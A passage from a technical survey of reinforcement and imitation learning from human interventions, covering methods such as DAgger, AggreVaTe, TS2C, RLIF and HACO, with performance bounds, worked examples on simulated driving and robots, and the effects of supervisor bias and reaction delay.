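Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not rule out their learner repeating a mentor's mistake, such as running a red light without a collision, because the mistake is no longer unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues' imitator treats accidents as part of the mentor's policy and may repeat them as often as the mentor makes them.

Plaut and colleagues describe a method from Kosoy (2019) in which the learner approaches the best possible reward even with an unskilled mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The analysis requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the world.

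### Knowing when to ask and noticing in time

Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who guards a learner by watching it may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. The learner might find a complicated route to failure that no person would. A learner that asks for help avoids this weakness because it relies only on the mentor's own safe behaviour, which is easier to check than the mentor's ability to foresee what an unfamiliar machine will do.

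The learner must then recognize for itself which states are unfamiliar. If its sensors can't tell black ice from wet asphalt, the distance between the two states is zero, and the learner drives on without asking for help. A supervisor who is watching and can see the ice might still step in. The supervisor can also catch mistakes in familiar states, where the learner wouldn't ask.

Combining a learner that asks for help with a supervisor who watches it could help a great deal if the two fail independently. Suppose the learner meets ten unfamiliar dangers, the supervisor misses one in five, and the learner fails to recognise one in twenty as unfamiliar. On average, the supervisor alone would miss two dangers, the learner alone would miss 0.5, and the two together would miss 0.1. But a danger that looks ordinary to the learner may well look ordinary to the supervisor too, which would make the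 combination less effective.

Timing is still a problem when the learner can ask for help. The theorems assume that the mentor answers within the current step, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres if a person takes two seconds to look up. The learner would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation that far ahead, or be able to stop safely while it waits.

Frequent short handovers are also tiring for people. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and colleagues (2021) in which the learner starts asking for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold and keeps asking until the estimate falls below a second, lower threshold. The supervisor answers more questions in total, but in fewer and longer stretches.

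## When the learner becomes better than its supervisor

Most of the guarantees so far compare the learner with its supervisor or mentor. People often hope the learner will outperform its supervisor, especially if the supervisor is a tired operator or a half-trained program. Whether this is possible depends on what information the learner gets besides interventions and corrections.

### Two tasks that look the same

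Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slower one. A cautious supervisor always follows the slower car and takes over if the learner tries to overtake. Suppose following is worth 50. In task A, the passengers are in a hurry and overtaking is worth 100. In task B, overtaking frightens them and is worth 0. The supervisor behaves the same way in both tasks.

A method that learns only from interventions and corrections gets the same data in both tasks, so it ends up overtaking with the same probability $p$. Its gap to the best policy is $50(1-p)$ in task A and $50p$ in task B. These add up to 50, so one of the gaps is at least 25, however much data the learner collects. For any two tasks that the learner can't tell apart,

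$$\max\{\text{gap}_A,\text{gap}_B\}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\min_\pi\Big[(V_A^*-V_A^\pi)+(V_B^*-V_B^\pi)\Big]$$

because the learner ends up with the same policy in both, and the larger of two gaps is at least their average.

A learner that must never do worse than this supervisor has to choose $p=0$, because any overtaking loses reward in task B, but then it can't improve on the supervisor in task A. This limit doesn't contradict results on learning from a supervisor whose random errors average out, because assuming that the most common label is right gives the learner information about the task.

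To do better, the learner needs something that differs between the two tasks. It could see the task reward. The supervisor could choose not to intervene when the learner overtakes in task A, even if they would never overtake themselves. Or the learner could use another policy that overtakes only when it's worthwhile.

### Improving on the supervisor one step at a time

If the learner can see the reward, it can estimate the supervisor's value function and choose the best action by that standard:

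$$\pi_+(s)=\arg\max_a Q^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}(s,a)$$

This *greedy* policy is at least as good as the supervisor from every state. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) derives this well-known fact from the performance difference lemma. The best action is worth at least as much as the supervisor's own, so the greedy policy's advantage over the supervisor is never negative, and neither is its average.

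On the sloping road, a supervisor's policy of coasting in the centre and steering on the shoulder has a value of 5.26 at $\gamma=0.9$. Steering once in the centre and then letting this supervisor drive has a value of $1+0.9\times5.26\approx5.74$, or 0.47 more. The greedy learner steers every time, so it gains $0.47/0.1\approx4.7$ in total and reaches the maximum of 10.

AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell presented in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, learns such a policy from experience. The learner drives until a random time and tries one action, then the supervisor drives to the end. The program records the total cost from the trial action onwards. After each round, the learner retrains on all the costs recorded so far. DAgger, by contrast, treats all disagreements with the supervisor alike. Ross and Bagnell point out that it might learn to drive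 straight off a cliff, because the supervisor's actions are easy to imitate once the car is falling.

The published guarantee is that, with enough rounds and unlimited drives per round, the learner's shortfall against the supervisor is at most $H\varepsilon_N$. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss per step of the best policy in the learner's class, compared with always taking the greedy action. This bound alone doesn't prove any improvement, because the last step of the proof drops a useful term. Cheng and colleagues keep it. Averaged over the rounds,

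$$V^{\pi}=V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}+H\,(\Delta_N-\varepsilon_N-\gamma_N)$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the average regret, as before, and $\Delta_N$ is the average advantage of the greedy action in the states the learner visits. With $H=50$, $\Delta_N=0.1$ and total errors of 0.04, the learner beats the supervisor by 3. If the errors are larger than $\Delta_N$, the learner is worse than the supervisor.

AggreVaTe gets the value of only one action per drive, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with DAgger and refining the result with AggreVaTe. The trial actions are also risky, because the supervisor may take over too late to keep the car out of a ditch.

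A supervisor who is much better than the learner can also mislead it. In another of Ross and Bagnell's examples, the supervisor takes a short road between two cliffs, though there is a longer road without cliffs. If the learner can't drive well enough for the short road, it should take the long one. But the supervisor's costs are lower on the short road, so AggreVaTe sends the learner there, and it eventually falls off.

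Greedy improvement also misses gains that need several new actions in a row. Suppose a shortcut requires two turns that the supervisor never makes. If the learner makes only the first turn, the supervisor drives back to the main road, and the detour loses 2. The greedy learner therefore never makes the first turn, even if making both would gain 20.

### Letting the learner finish the drive

One remedy is to let the learner complete some of the drives after the trial action. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) does this in LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), where the supervisor finishes with probability $\beta$ and the learner finishes otherwise. LOLS was developed for language tasks such as parsing, in which a program builds the grammatical structure of a sentence through a series of decisions.

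Let $G$ be the sum, over all time steps, of what the learner could gain by changing its decisions at that step alone. In terms of reward, their theorem is

$$\beta\,\big(V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}\big)+(1-\beta)\,G\ \le\ H e_N$$

where $e_N$ is the learner's average training error. With $\beta=0.5$ and a right side of 1, a learner that only matches its supervisor can have at most 2 left to gain from such changes. A learner that already beats the supervisor by 5 can have up to 7 left. So a learner with a small training error is either hard to improve by changing single decisions or already much better than its supervisor.

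The theorem doesn't guarantee that $e_N$ is small, though. The learner has to choose one action for two possible continuations, and the best action on average may not be the best for either, so some error can remain even if the learner can represent every policy. Chang and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that changes one decision at a time may need on the order of $2^H$ updates (about $10^{15}$ for 50 decisions) to reach a policy that no single change improves.

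In the parsing tests, the learner performed much better than this worst case. The table gives the percentage of words that the learner attached to the right place in the sentence structure. The columns differ in which policy completed the sentence after a trial action, and the mixture uses $\beta=0.5$.

| Supervisor | Supervisor completes | Mixture (LOLS) | Learner completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
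| Arbitrary choices unless the right one is obvious | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary choices throughout | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The method in the last column doesn't use the supervisor, so its spread of 0.7 points gives a rough idea of the variation due to chance. LOLS lost only about one point when the optimal supervisor was replaced by one that chose arbitrarily.

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, instead adjusts how far ahead the learner looks before it relies on the supervisor's value. Its setting $\lambda$ ranges from 0, which gives AggreVaTe's one-step improvement, to 1, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning. With a larger $\lambda$, the learner can credit both turns of the shortcut, but the training signal is noisier, so learning may need more drives. In the equation for AggreVaTe, $\varepsilon_N$ can become negative when $\lambda>0$, because the best policy may outperform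 the greedy one.

They tested this with one weak supervisor on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. With $\lambda=0$ the learner clearly outperformed the supervisor but fell short of the best possible score. It scored higher with $\lambda=0.9$, but the score didn't rise steadily with $\lambda$, since $\lambda=0.5$ gave the worst result.

### A guard that permits improvement

In TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), a method by Xue and colleagues, the supervisor is a program that can take over from the learner while the learner trains on the task reward with an off-policy algorithm. The program first drives for 50,000 steps, with some random noise, to train ten estimates of its own value function. After that, it takes over when the average estimate for the learner's action is clearly lower than for its own, or when the estimates disagree too much. The learner receives a penalty on the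 step before each takeover.

The learner trains on states that the executed policy visits, which may not be the ones it will meet alone. Let $D(s)=\sum_a|\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)|$ be the disagreement in state $s$, which is at most 2. Xue and colleagues prove

$$\sum_s\big|d^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}}[D(s)],\qquad \rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}}[g(s)D(s)]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}}[D(s)]}$$

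Multiplying out $\rho$ leaves only the disagreement during takeovers, so disagreement while the learner is driving doesn't matter here.

$\rho$ can be high even when takeovers are rare. Suppose the supervisor is in control 5% of the time, with a disagreement of 1 during takeovers and 0.02 otherwise. Then $\rho$ is about 0.72. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 4.95, although the left side can't exceed 2. If the supervisor were in control only 1% of the time, the bound would fall to 0.99. In their experiments, Xue and colleagues chose thresholds that kept takeovers below 5% of steps.

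They then compare two gates. The first tests for resemblance and fires if the learner is too unlikely to do what the supervisor would do:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{sup}}}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]<c$$

With this gate, the executed policy's value is tied to the supervisor's from above as well as below:

$$\big|V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}\big|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\rho)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\text{Ent}-c}$$

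where $\text{Ent}$ is the average entropy of the supervisor's policy. The published statement has a misprint, with the supervisor's value where the executed policy's should be, but the last line of the proof has the right one.

The car therefore never overtakes, because the gate rejects any action unlike following. The bound is numerically very high. A deterministic supervisor has zero entropy, so the gate requires the learner to choose the supervisor's action with some minimum probability. If that minimum is 90%, $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards are at most 1, the bound without the factor $1-\rho$ is about 46, while the maximum return is 10. Reducing the bound to 5 would require a minimum probability of about 99.9%.

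The entropy term has the wrong sign for a supervisor who acts randomly. The proof's steps give $\sqrt{-\text{Ent}-c}$, so at a fixed threshold, a more random supervisor makes the bound on the difference between the two values tighter. This is the opposite of Xue and colleagues' interpretation.

The second gate, which TS2C uses, is the value gate that tolerates losses of up to $\delta$ by the supervisor's own standard. The published theorem adds a factor of $1-\rho$ to the floor given earlier for this gate:

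$$V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \ge\ V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-\frac{(1-\rho)\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound is correct only without the factor $1-\rho$, which the appendix omits when it restates the bound. A counterexample to the version with the factor uses the sloping road, the supervisor that always steers, and a learner that coasts half the time in the centre and always on the shoulder. The learner loses 0.45 in the centre, so with $\delta=0.45$ the gate fires only on the shoulder. Since $\rho$ is 0.47, the published bound would guarantee a value of at least $10-0.53\times4.5\approx7.63$, but the executed policy is worth 6.90.

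The error comes from using $\rho$, which weights states by disagreement, to average a loss of value. The correct factor is the share of discounted time without a takeover, here 0.69. This gives a lower bound of $10-0.69\times4.5\approx6.90$, which equals the executed policy's value. The bound for the resemblance gate needs the same correction.

Xue and colleagues prefer the value gate partly because its bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The comparison is not clear-cut, because $c$ limits a log-probability while $\delta$ limits a loss of reward. One action can lose as much as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with a large $\delta$ the value gate's bound can also scale with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

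### Why removing a ceiling is not enough

The theorem for the value gate sets no upper bound on the learner's value, but its lower bound is still below the supervisor's value. A perfect copy of the supervisor meets this bound, and so does a learner that is worse by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The learner can surpass the supervisor only if its training on the task reward succeeds, and Xue and colleagues don't prove that it will.

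The gate always passes an action that has a higher value than the supervisor's action under the supervisor's value function, so it never blocks the greedy policy. The first turn of the shortcut is worth 2 less than the supervisor's action by that measure, so it passes only if $\delta$ is at least 2. Raising $\delta$ lets the learner depart further from the supervisor's usual behavior, but it also weakens the performance floor.

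The bound on training cost has a similar trade-off. Let $C^\pi$ be the discounted total of safety penalties, and let the gate judge actions by reward minus $w$ times the penalty. Applying the value bound to this combined reward and rearranging gives

$$C^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \le\ C^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}+\frac{\delta}{w(1-\gamma)}+\frac{V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}}{w}$$

Suppose the supervisor's own cost is 0.5, with $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$ and $w=5$. The bound is 1.5 if the executed policy earns the same reward as the supervisor, and 5.5 if it earns 20 more. The gate would allow up to four extra violations for that extra reward, because $w$ counts each violation as 5 units of reward. A larger $w$ tightens the bound but also makes the gate reject more of the risky actions that might earn a higher reward.

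In experiments, the learner surpassed its supervisor. Xue and colleagues trained it on 100 simulated roads and tested it on 50 others. The supervisors were snapshots of a program at three stages of its training. TS2C converged to a similar level with all three, within 200,000 steps. EGPO and another method that relies on takeovers did much worse with the medium and weak supervisors. TS2C also had lower training costs than either method.

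When Xue and colleagues replaced TS2C's gate with one based on resemblance to the supervisor, it performed poorly. This is consistent with the mechanism that limits performance under the first gate. TS2C outperformed learning without a supervisor on each of three simulated control tasks. EGPO was best on the simplest task, a pendulum with a single control, probably because the supervisor's actions needed only slight adjustment there.

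No theorem in the paper covers the learner's improvement over its supervisor. The driving tests used a value threshold of 1.2, which allows a loss of 120 at $\gamma=0.99$. The reward for reaching the destination was only 20, so even the guaranteed performance floor was probably uninformative.

### When the supervisor judges better than they drive

In the overtaking example, a supervisor with good judgement would let the learner overtake in task A and stop it in task B, so the interventions would provide the missing information. RLIF uses this idea, and the one-sided bound for warnings supports it if the gate compares the learner with the reference policy.

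Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated robots, with supervisors whose own skill at controlling the robot ranged from nearly useless to expert. The supervisor judged actions by a separately trained reference value. The table shows results with the weakest supervisor on each task. For the hopper and the walker, the figures are scores on which 100 is expert performance. For the robot hand that turns a pen, they are success rates.

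| Task and supervisor's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | Cloning the starting recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |

The last column matters because every method started with recordings of expert-level behaviour, 50 for the hopper and the pen and 10 for the walker. RLIF's learner was therefore never limited to what the weak supervisor could show it. On the hopper, cloning those recordings scored 65, so comparing RLIF's 108 with HG-DAgger's 25 overstates what the interventions contributed. HG-DAgger probably scored so low because the weak supervisor's labels undid what it had learned from the recordings. On the pen task, the margins of error for RLIF and cloning overlap.

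RLIF scored 75 on the hopper even with random interventions, which carry no information about mistakes. The recordings contain no penalties, so a learner that tries to avoid penalties may favour the recorded behaviour. On the walker, random interventions gave only 19, so well-timed interventions made a large difference there.

A more direct test is to change the supervisor's judgement but not their corrections. For the walker with a 20% supervisor, Luo and colleagues took the reference value from policies at 10%, 60% and 110% of the expert's level. RLIF scored 34, 67 and 103. With the best reference, it scored between 100 and 109 for every supervisor they tried. We would expect this pattern from the one-sided bound for warnings, which depends on the reference policy and not on the corrections.

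However, the theorems do not guarantee these results. The gate in these tests compared the learner's action with the supervisor's, so it would seldom trigger an intervention by a weak supervisor once the learner is better. The gate also ignored any loss below about 3% of the action's value. At $\gamma=0.99$, such losses could add up to three times the total value, which makes the bound uninformative.

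The choice of learning algorithm also mattered a great deal. With IQL, another standard algorithm, the same kind of interventions gave a score of 25 on the hopper. The theorem assumes that the learner maximises the intervention reward exactly. A test on a 6-by-6 grid comes closer to meeting this assumption, because a program can compute the best policy there. In that test, RLIF learned the right path to the goal from interventions alone.

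Luo and colleagues had a person supervise a real robot as it learned to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds, the robot succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. Here training started from five deliberately poor recordings, so expert recordings can't explain the result. The tests support the idea that the timing of a real person's interventions is informative enough to learn from, though a high success rate doesn't establish that the robot became better than the person.

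### Learning from other policies

Another policy, used as a prior, can supply what the supervisor leaves out, but only if it reflects the true task. A prior that overtakes 80% of the time would help in task A and hurt in task B. If the learner starts from the same prior in both tasks, it still can't tell them apart, so the limit still applies.

RIFT's 2026 results are consistent with this. Its useful priors imitated the supervisor, the policy that operated the stop button, so the learner had little room to surpass the supervisor, though it could surpass its prior. The guarantee of fewer interventions doesn't cover that gain in task reward.

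Several supervisors can be more useful than one if each is good at something different. Cheng and colleagues compare the learner with the best of the supervisors in each state:

$$f(s)=\max_k V^{\pi_k}(s)$$

Suppose one supervisor on the sloping road steers in the centre but coasts on the shoulder, and another does the reverse. From the shoulder, the first earns 0 and the second 4.74. A learner that follows whichever supervisor has the higher value in the current state copies the second on the shoulder and the first in the centre. It therefore steers in both places and earns 9, more than either supervisor.

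From any state, this never does worse than the best single supervisor. If supervisor $k$ is best in state $s$, their next action leads to states where $f$ is at least $V^{\pi_k}$, so that action is worth at least $f(s)$ in total. The performance difference lemma also holds with $f$ in place of a policy's value, which completes the proof.

If one supervisor is best everywhere, a learner that follows the best supervisor only copies that one. MAMBA therefore acts greedily on $f$, which also guarantees at least the best supervisor's value and can improve on a single supervisor as before. The learner still needs the task reward to find out where each supervisor is better. Without the reward, it has no way to choose between two supervisors who disagree about overtaking.

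In Cheng and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, adding weaker supervisors to the best one often helped the learner improve faster. The benefit shrank on the more complicated robots, because the learner had to estimate a separate value function for each supervisor from the same number of runs.

*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies two weaknesses of MAMBA: it needs a lot of data, and it isn't robust when all the supervisors are poor. The paper's method, RPI, expands the set of policies the learner compares itself with, so the learner can keep improving on its own when no supervisor is worth following.

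## How consistent and how prompt the supervisor must be

Most of these theorems assume a supervisor who applies the same standard throughout, judges each action on its own and reacts before the next action. Human supervisors get tired, change their minds and may take half a second or more to react. The table shows what the main guarantees assume.

| Guarantee | What the supervisor responds to | Errors it allows | Time to react | Safety of the corrections |
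|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger nearly matches its supervisor | every state the learner visits | wrong labels, which the learner may copy | any, since labels can come later | no assumption |
| EIL's learner rarely leaves the good-enough set | actions outside a fixed set | few, since they add to the loss | within a known window | no assumption |
| RLIF's learner comes close to the better of supervisor and reference | current state and action | random ones, if reliability $q$ is above one half | one step | no assumption, but the gate must not flag them |
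| RIFT's learner triggers no more interventions than its prior | current state and action | any | same step | no assumption |
| EGPO and HACO limit unsafe actions in training | current state and action | missed dangers in HACO, none in EGPO | same step | nearly safe in every state |
| SAILR limits failures with and without the guard | current state and action | small errors in the estimated risk | same step | nearly safe from the start of the drive |
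| TS2C's executed policy earns almost as much as the supervisor | current state | losses of up to $\delta$ per step | same step | no assumption |
| Learners that ask for help do nearly as well as their mentor | the learner's request | none | same step | as safe as the learner has to be |

The proofs also treat the supervisor's standard as fixed, although some of them don't need to.

### Random errors and biased errors

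RLIF's learner has to detect the difference in average reward between unflagged and flagged actions. This difference is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$, which is 0.9 for a supervisor with $q=0.95$ and 0.2 for one with $q=0.6$. With the less reliable supervisor, the difference is 4.5 times smaller, so the learner has to estimate rewards 4.5 times as precisely. The number of steps in Luo and colleagues' bound grows with the square of this precision, so it is about 20 times as large.

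For example, suppose the learner tries one action repeatedly and judges it by the supervisor's most common response. With $q=0.95$, the learner needs only three tries to judge the action correctly more than 99% of the time. With $q=0.6$, it needs about 130 tries to reach the same accuracy.

If the supervisor misses a share $m$ of flagged actions and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the others, the difference becomes $1-m-f$. The supervisor can therefore miss most mistakes, as long as they intervene more often on flagged actions than on unflagged ones. Consistent with this, RIFT succeeded with a gate that missed 99% of the steps that required a stop.

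These calculations hold only if the supervisor's error rates are the same in every state. Suppose a supervisor dislikes tunnels and takes over on 30% of steps inside one, however well the car drives. On another route of the same length, the car makes mistakes, but the supervisor is more relaxed and takes over on only 10% of steps. A learner that minimises takeovers will choose the route with the mistakes, and more data makes this choice more likely.

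If bias changes the probability of a takeover by at most $b$ in any state, the learner can lose up to $2b/(1-\gamma)$ in intervention reward. With $b=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 2. For a gate that compares the learner with the reference policy, an intervention-reward loss of 2 can increase the loss in task value by $2u_{\text{ref}}$, where $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the most task value a mistake can lose. If $u_{\text{ref}}$ is 2, the increase is at most 4 out of 100. Beside a ditch, a mistake can lose so much that the bound becomes useless.

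A changing standard does less harm than bias if the learner keeps its old data. Suppose the supervisor has a tolerance of 0.05 for the first fifth of training and 0.5 afterwards. In states the learner visits at the same rate throughout, an action that loses 0.2 triggers a takeover a fifth of the time, so it still looks worse than an action that never triggers one. The signal is five times weaker, so the learner needs about 25 times as much data. In states the learner first reaches late in training, it learns only from the lenient standard, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound on its loss rises from 5 to 50.

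### What a late reaction does

At ten steps per second, a supervisor's half-second reaction time lasts 5 steps, or a tenth of a 50-step robot episode. RLIF penalises the step just before the takeover, so it penalises an action taken 5 steps after the mistake.

Discounting passes the penalty back to earlier actions, but this can fail completely if the state doesn't record what happened before. Suppose a car can either pass a parked van safely or clip its mirror, and both actions lead to the same position beyond the van. The supervisor reacts one step late and takes over in that position whenever the car has clipped the mirror, which happens on a fifth of passes. In ordinary value learning, an action's estimated value is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Both actions earn 0 immediately and lead to the same state, worth about $-0.2$, so they get the same estimated value.

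Adding the past $k$ steps to the state solves this problem, because the position after a clipped mirror then counts as a different state. This restores the *Markov property*, meaning that the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. But it multiplies the number of states. If every action has a fixed outcome, $S$ states and $A$ actions give up to $SA^k$ histories. With two actions and $k=5$, this is 32 times as many states, which would turn the 500 million steps in the earlier RLIF example into 16 billion, or about 50 years of driving. If outcomes are random, there can be up to $S^{k+1}A^k$ histories, which is $3.2\times10^{13}$ for 100 states with the same two actions and $k=5$.

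A known, constant delay is much easier to correct, because the program can move each penalty back by $k$ steps. If the delay varies between 2 and 8 steps, no single shift is right, and penalising the whole window also penalises good actions. In practice, most mistakes have a lasting effect on the state, such as a car being off centre, so delays often do less harm than in the van example.

For a guard, the danger is what happens before the takeover. Let $p$ be the probability per step that the learner starts something dangerous that the supervisor will notice, and let $h$ be the chance of harm in each of the $k$ steps before they react. If each danger causes at most one violation, HACO's bound becomes

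$$\bar V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\varepsilon+\kappa+p\big(1-(1-h)^k\big)\Big]$$

Without a delay, the bound in the earlier example was 1.1. With $p=0.05$ and $h=0.02$, it rises to 1.58 for a delay of half a second and to 2.76 for two seconds. These bounds hold only if the correction is still safe in the state the car has reached by then.

On the sloping road, a supervisor who reacts one step late can't save a car that coasts on the shoulder. They would have to react when it first coasts in the centre, where coasting loses only 0.9. A slow supervisor therefore needs a lower tolerance than a quick one.

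### How people actually intervene

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. This produced 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers judged the actions using value functions from separately trained expert policies.

By this measure, the robot's actions just before takeovers were hardly worse than its actions at other times, but its progress over the last $k$ steps, $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, did differ. People took over after the value had stopped rising or had begun to fall.

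This may be partly because single mistakes are hard to notice in such tasks. If the only reward is for finishing, one wasted step reduces the value by 1% at $\gamma=0.99$, while thirty reduce it by 26%.

Their gate, the progress-aware model, intervenes with one of two probabilities:

$$g=\begin{cases}p_{\text{stalled}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<m\\ p_{\text{other}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

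They chose one $k$ (up to 32 steps) and one $m$ for all participants and tasks, then tested the model on held-out data. In the table, *precision* is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and *recall* is the share of actual interventions the model predicted. The last two columns follow from these figures if the random model's precision equals the overall intervention rate.

| Model of the gate | Precision | Recall | Interventions where the model predicts one | Interventions elsewhere |
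|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| Loss from the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

For the gate that RLIF assumes, the signal $1-m-f$ is about 0.045, the same as for a reliability of $q=0.52$. For stalled progress it is about 0.13. These figures probably understate how consistent people are, because a takeover that comes two steps after the predicted moment counts as an error. Still, these eight people behaved very differently from a supervisor with $q=0.95$.

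Their corrections were also poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps remaining to the goal after each action by the number remaining after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before.

They then tested whether a simulated supervisor could predict which learning methods work with people. Four participants supervised six methods on two tasks, for 48 runs in total. Ranked by final success, the six methods came out in the same order with the progress-aware model as with people, a rank correlation of 1. A random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But this is a single ranking from four people, and two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL. The success rates may also have differed even though the order matched.

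According to the paper, participants in the first study intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If Teegavarapu and colleagues explained the task in those terms, the instructions may partly explain when participants intervened.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Because the delay varies, a program can't correct for it by moving every penalty back by the same number of steps. However, watching a video is different from supervising a real robot, and the operators may have become bored or begun to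 remember the failures.

### Gates with memory can be more informative

A supervisor who responds to recent history makes learning harder but may give the learner a stronger guarantee. In a task with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away and $\gamma=0.99$, a gate that checks each action separately with a tolerance of 0.01 lets the robot wait forever, as in the earlier lander example.

Now suppose the supervisor requires the value to rise by at least 0.02 in every 10 steps. The value starts at about 0.37 and can't exceed 1, so it can rise by 0.02 at most 31 times. A robot that never triggers a takeover therefore reaches the goal within about 320 steps.

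A fixed progress requirement $m$ doesn't suit every distance from the goal. A goal $d$ steps away is worth $\gamma^d$, so even a perfect robot more than about 165 steps away gains less than 0.02 in 10 steps, and the supervisor would interrupt it needlessly. If $m$ is zero or negative, the robot can stand still without triggering the gate.

The supervisor in Zhu and colleagues' model, who adds up costs over a window of recent steps, also gives a useful bound. Let the cost of an action be its loss of value compared with optimal driving, so that no cost is negative. If the total over any $w$ steps stays below a limit $B$, the performance difference lemma gives

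$$V^*-V^{\pi}\ \le\ B\,(1+\gamma^w+\gamma^{2w}+\dots)=\frac{B}{1-\gamma^w}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $w=30$ and $B=1$, the learner loses at most 3.8, compared with 100 for a gate that allows a loss of 1 on every step. If distraction raises $B$ to 4, the bound is still only about 15.

Both results apply to a learner that never triggers the gate. Such a policy is harder to find when the gate has memory, because the learner may have to take its own recent history into account.

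### Methods for late and inconsistent takeovers

Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was. A rating of 1 means a minor mistake, 2 means a mistake that would cause a crash within 10 steps, 3 means a critical situation, and 4 means it was already too late. Their method treats the rating as a limit on accumulated cost. A stretch of driving that led to a takeover at a limit of 3 must have a total cost above 3, while a stretch without a takeover at a limit of 2 can have a total cost of at most 2. The learner fits a cost function to many such comparisons, then trains to copy the corrections and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere.

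They tested this on simulated roads with human supervisors. In the table, "ended early" means the vehicle crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| | Zhu and colleagues' method | HG-DAgger | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, average distance | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Highway, ended early | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout, completed | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Roundabout, ended early | 24% | 36% | 30% |
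| Intersection, completed | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Intersection, ended early | 40% | 45% | 44% |

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the limit they had asked the supervisor to aim for, the distance on the highway fell to 706. The comparisons were not enough by themselves. The method also trains its cost function to penalise departures from the supervisor's own actions, and the distance was 381 both without this part and with this part alone.

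A test on a simulated humanoid shows the effect of delay more directly. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when takeovers were prompt, 3,714 when they were moderately delayed and 3,344 when they were late. With the late data, Zhu and colleagues' method scored 3,863, which closes about 60% of the gap between HG-DAgger's late and prompt scores. Most of these scores have a wide spread of around 300 points.

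RIFT coped with delay without any ratings. Pronovost and colleagues delayed their simulated supervisor's emergency stop by a fixed number of steps in Lunar Lander. RLIF landed successfully in 62% of flights with no delay, 27% to 46% with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and at most 2% with delays of 32 or 64 steps. RIFT landed successfully in at least 99% at every delay. Its prior already contained much of the information needed for landing, so it relied less on identifying which action was at fault. But the delay was constant within each run, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' videos.

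HACO changes the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues noticed that by the time a person takes over, the car may already be correcting its own mistake, and a fixed penalty would then punish a good action. They use

$$C(s,a)=1-\frac{a\cdot a_{\text{sup}}}{\|a\|\,\|a_{\text{sup}}\|}$$

where $a$ is the learner's action, $a_{\text{sup}}$ is the person's action, and both combine steering with acceleration or braking. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. In an ablation, a constant cost of 1 per takeover performed worse.

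This protects a good late action from blame, but it doesn't move the blame to the original mistake. The cost also doesn't depend on how strong an action is. If neither steers, and the learner brakes gently while the person brakes as hard as possible, the cost is 0.

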